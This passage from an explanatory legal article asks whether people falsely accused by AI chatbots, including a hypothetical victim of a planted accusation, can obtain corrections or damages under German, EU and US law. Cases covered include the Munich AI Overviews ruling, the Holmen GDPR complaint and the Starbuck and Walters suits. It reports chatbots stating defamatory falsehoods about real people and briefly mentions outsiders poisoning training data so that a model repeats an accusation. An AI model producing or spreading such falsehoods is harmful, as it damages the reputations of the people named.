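The Munich court went further, though only in a preliminary ruling. According to UTS (2026), it held Google directly responsible for AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to scams, and ordered the company to stop spreading the claims. ASIS International reports that the publishers had already sent Google a legal demand, but Google left the false information in place. Google argued that the content wasn't its own, but the court disagreed, finding that an AI Overview does more than list links. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reported in June that Google was contesting the decision.

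German law requires proof of fault for damages but not for an order to stop a false statement, so Varnham could benefit from such an order without proving that the developer was careless. But the Munich case concerned summaries built on search results, so it doesn't show how a court would treat a claim that exists only in a model's weights.

A person can also demand a correction under Europe's data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. The digital-rights group noyb relied on this rule in its complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely called a murderer. The group asked Norway's data-protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output, adjust its model to prevent inaccurate results, and pay a fine.

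Holmen's complaint doesn't depend on how the false story arose, so a similar complaint from Varnham might not have to prove that someone planted the accusation. It is less clear whether a claim spread across a model's weights counts as personal data that the developer holds. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board concluded that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. If they decide that it isn't, they still have to choose a remedy. An output filter might keep the accusation out of the model's answers without removing it from the model, while retraining would take longer and cost far more.

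### Who is responsible for a planted claim

If Varnham's enemy published the accusation on a web page, that enemy is the most obvious person to sue, because he wrote the falsehood and meant others to repeat it. Many legal systems can hold the original publisher responsible for reasonably foreseeable repetition. Varnham would still have to identify him, and a person with no money can't pay much compensation.

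Typing a false claim about someone into a private chat may not legally count as publishing it to another person. A human reviewer might read the claim, or a later model might repeat it to a stranger, but Varnham would have to link the reviewer's knowledge or the model's answer to the original chat. Liability may be clearer for anyone who shares the chatbot's accusation. Quinn Emanuel warns that people and companies that republish false AI output can also face defamation claims.

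Proof that an outsider had planted the claim would help the developer by making it harder to show that anyone at the company intended the result. Starbuck, for example, alleges that Google deliberately engineered its AI to harm him, and such proof would give another explanation for the falsehood.

It could also draw attention to the developer's precautions. Researchers have publicly described how outsiders can poison training data, so Varnham could argue that a careful developer would have checked for sudden accusations against little-known people. Eric Goldman's blog points to a weakness in this argument, though. The court in *Walters* gave OpenAI credit for following industry practice, but the largest developers more or less set that practice. If none of them checks for planted accusations, Varnham may struggle to show that a reasonable developer would.

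In the United States, a developer might also rely on Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for content that someone else provides. The defence seems stronger if the chatbot quotes the planted page word for word than if it writes a new accusation based on what it learned. Quinn Emanuel describes the law's application to AI output as unsettled. In *Bouck*, an early advertising case discussed in Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the court accepted that a platform's generative tools could make the platform a creator of unlawful content, but the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

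### What a warning to the developer changes

The developer may know nothing about Varnham or the accusation until she writes to it, but after that it can't so easily claim ignorance. Defamation law usually judges fault at the time of publication, so her letter wouldn't make earlier answers malicious. But a chatbot generates a new answer each time someone asks, and the developer has been warned before it publishes any later ones. Starbuck's case fits this pattern, because Google's legal department received his letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all 22 statements in the lawsuit.

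The letters' contents weren't before the court, and Starbuck will still have to prove that the people responsible for the AI's output acted with actual malice. Adams refused to assume that the legal department was the wrong place to send a warning. She also rejected Google's argument that Starbuck had to explain at this stage how the company could have fixed the problem.

That question is likely to come up again once there is evidence to examine. A developer can reasonably answer that it can't retrain a large model every time someone complains. It would have more trouble explaining why it hadn't tried a narrow output filter, especially if the false answer kept appearing for months. Companies do change what their systems show. The false AI Overview that led the musician Ashley MacIsaac to sue Google no longer appears, according to Search Engine Journal.

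Varnham's letter should therefore include the exact accusation, the questions that produced it, the dates, and evidence that it is false. It should also ask for a retraction. Walters hadn't asked for one, so he couldn't recover punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. Varnham should also keep evidence of lost work. The solar company in the Minnesota case has records of cancelled contracts, while Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

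### Whether a lawsuit could reach the training data

If Varnham's case survived an early attempt to dismiss it, she could ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence, a process called discovery. She could limit her request to, for example, every training document that contains her name, with its source and date. Because her name is rare, the developer could search for it without handing over the whole dataset. If the accusation came from live search, she would instead need records of the pages the system retrieved.

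Courts have already dealt with requests for this kind of material in copyright cases. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors inspect training data on a secured computer with no internet access. In a case brought by news publishers, a judge later ordered the company to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Removing those details could defeat Varnham's search, because her name might be removed as well. She would need the developer to search the original chats.

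Evidence from a lawsuit doesn't automatically become public. In Walters's case, a clinic at New York University's law school asked the judge to open sealed parts of the record, and neither side objected. The Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) found that no one had shown that harm to anyone's privacy clearly outweighed the public interest. A developer would probably fight harder to keep training data sealed, since competitors could learn from it and it might contain other people's conversations.

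Many disputes end before they get that far. The court sent Battle's claim to arbitration, which usually takes place in private. Starbuck had also sued Meta over false statements by its AI, and they settled in August 2025, about three months after he sued.
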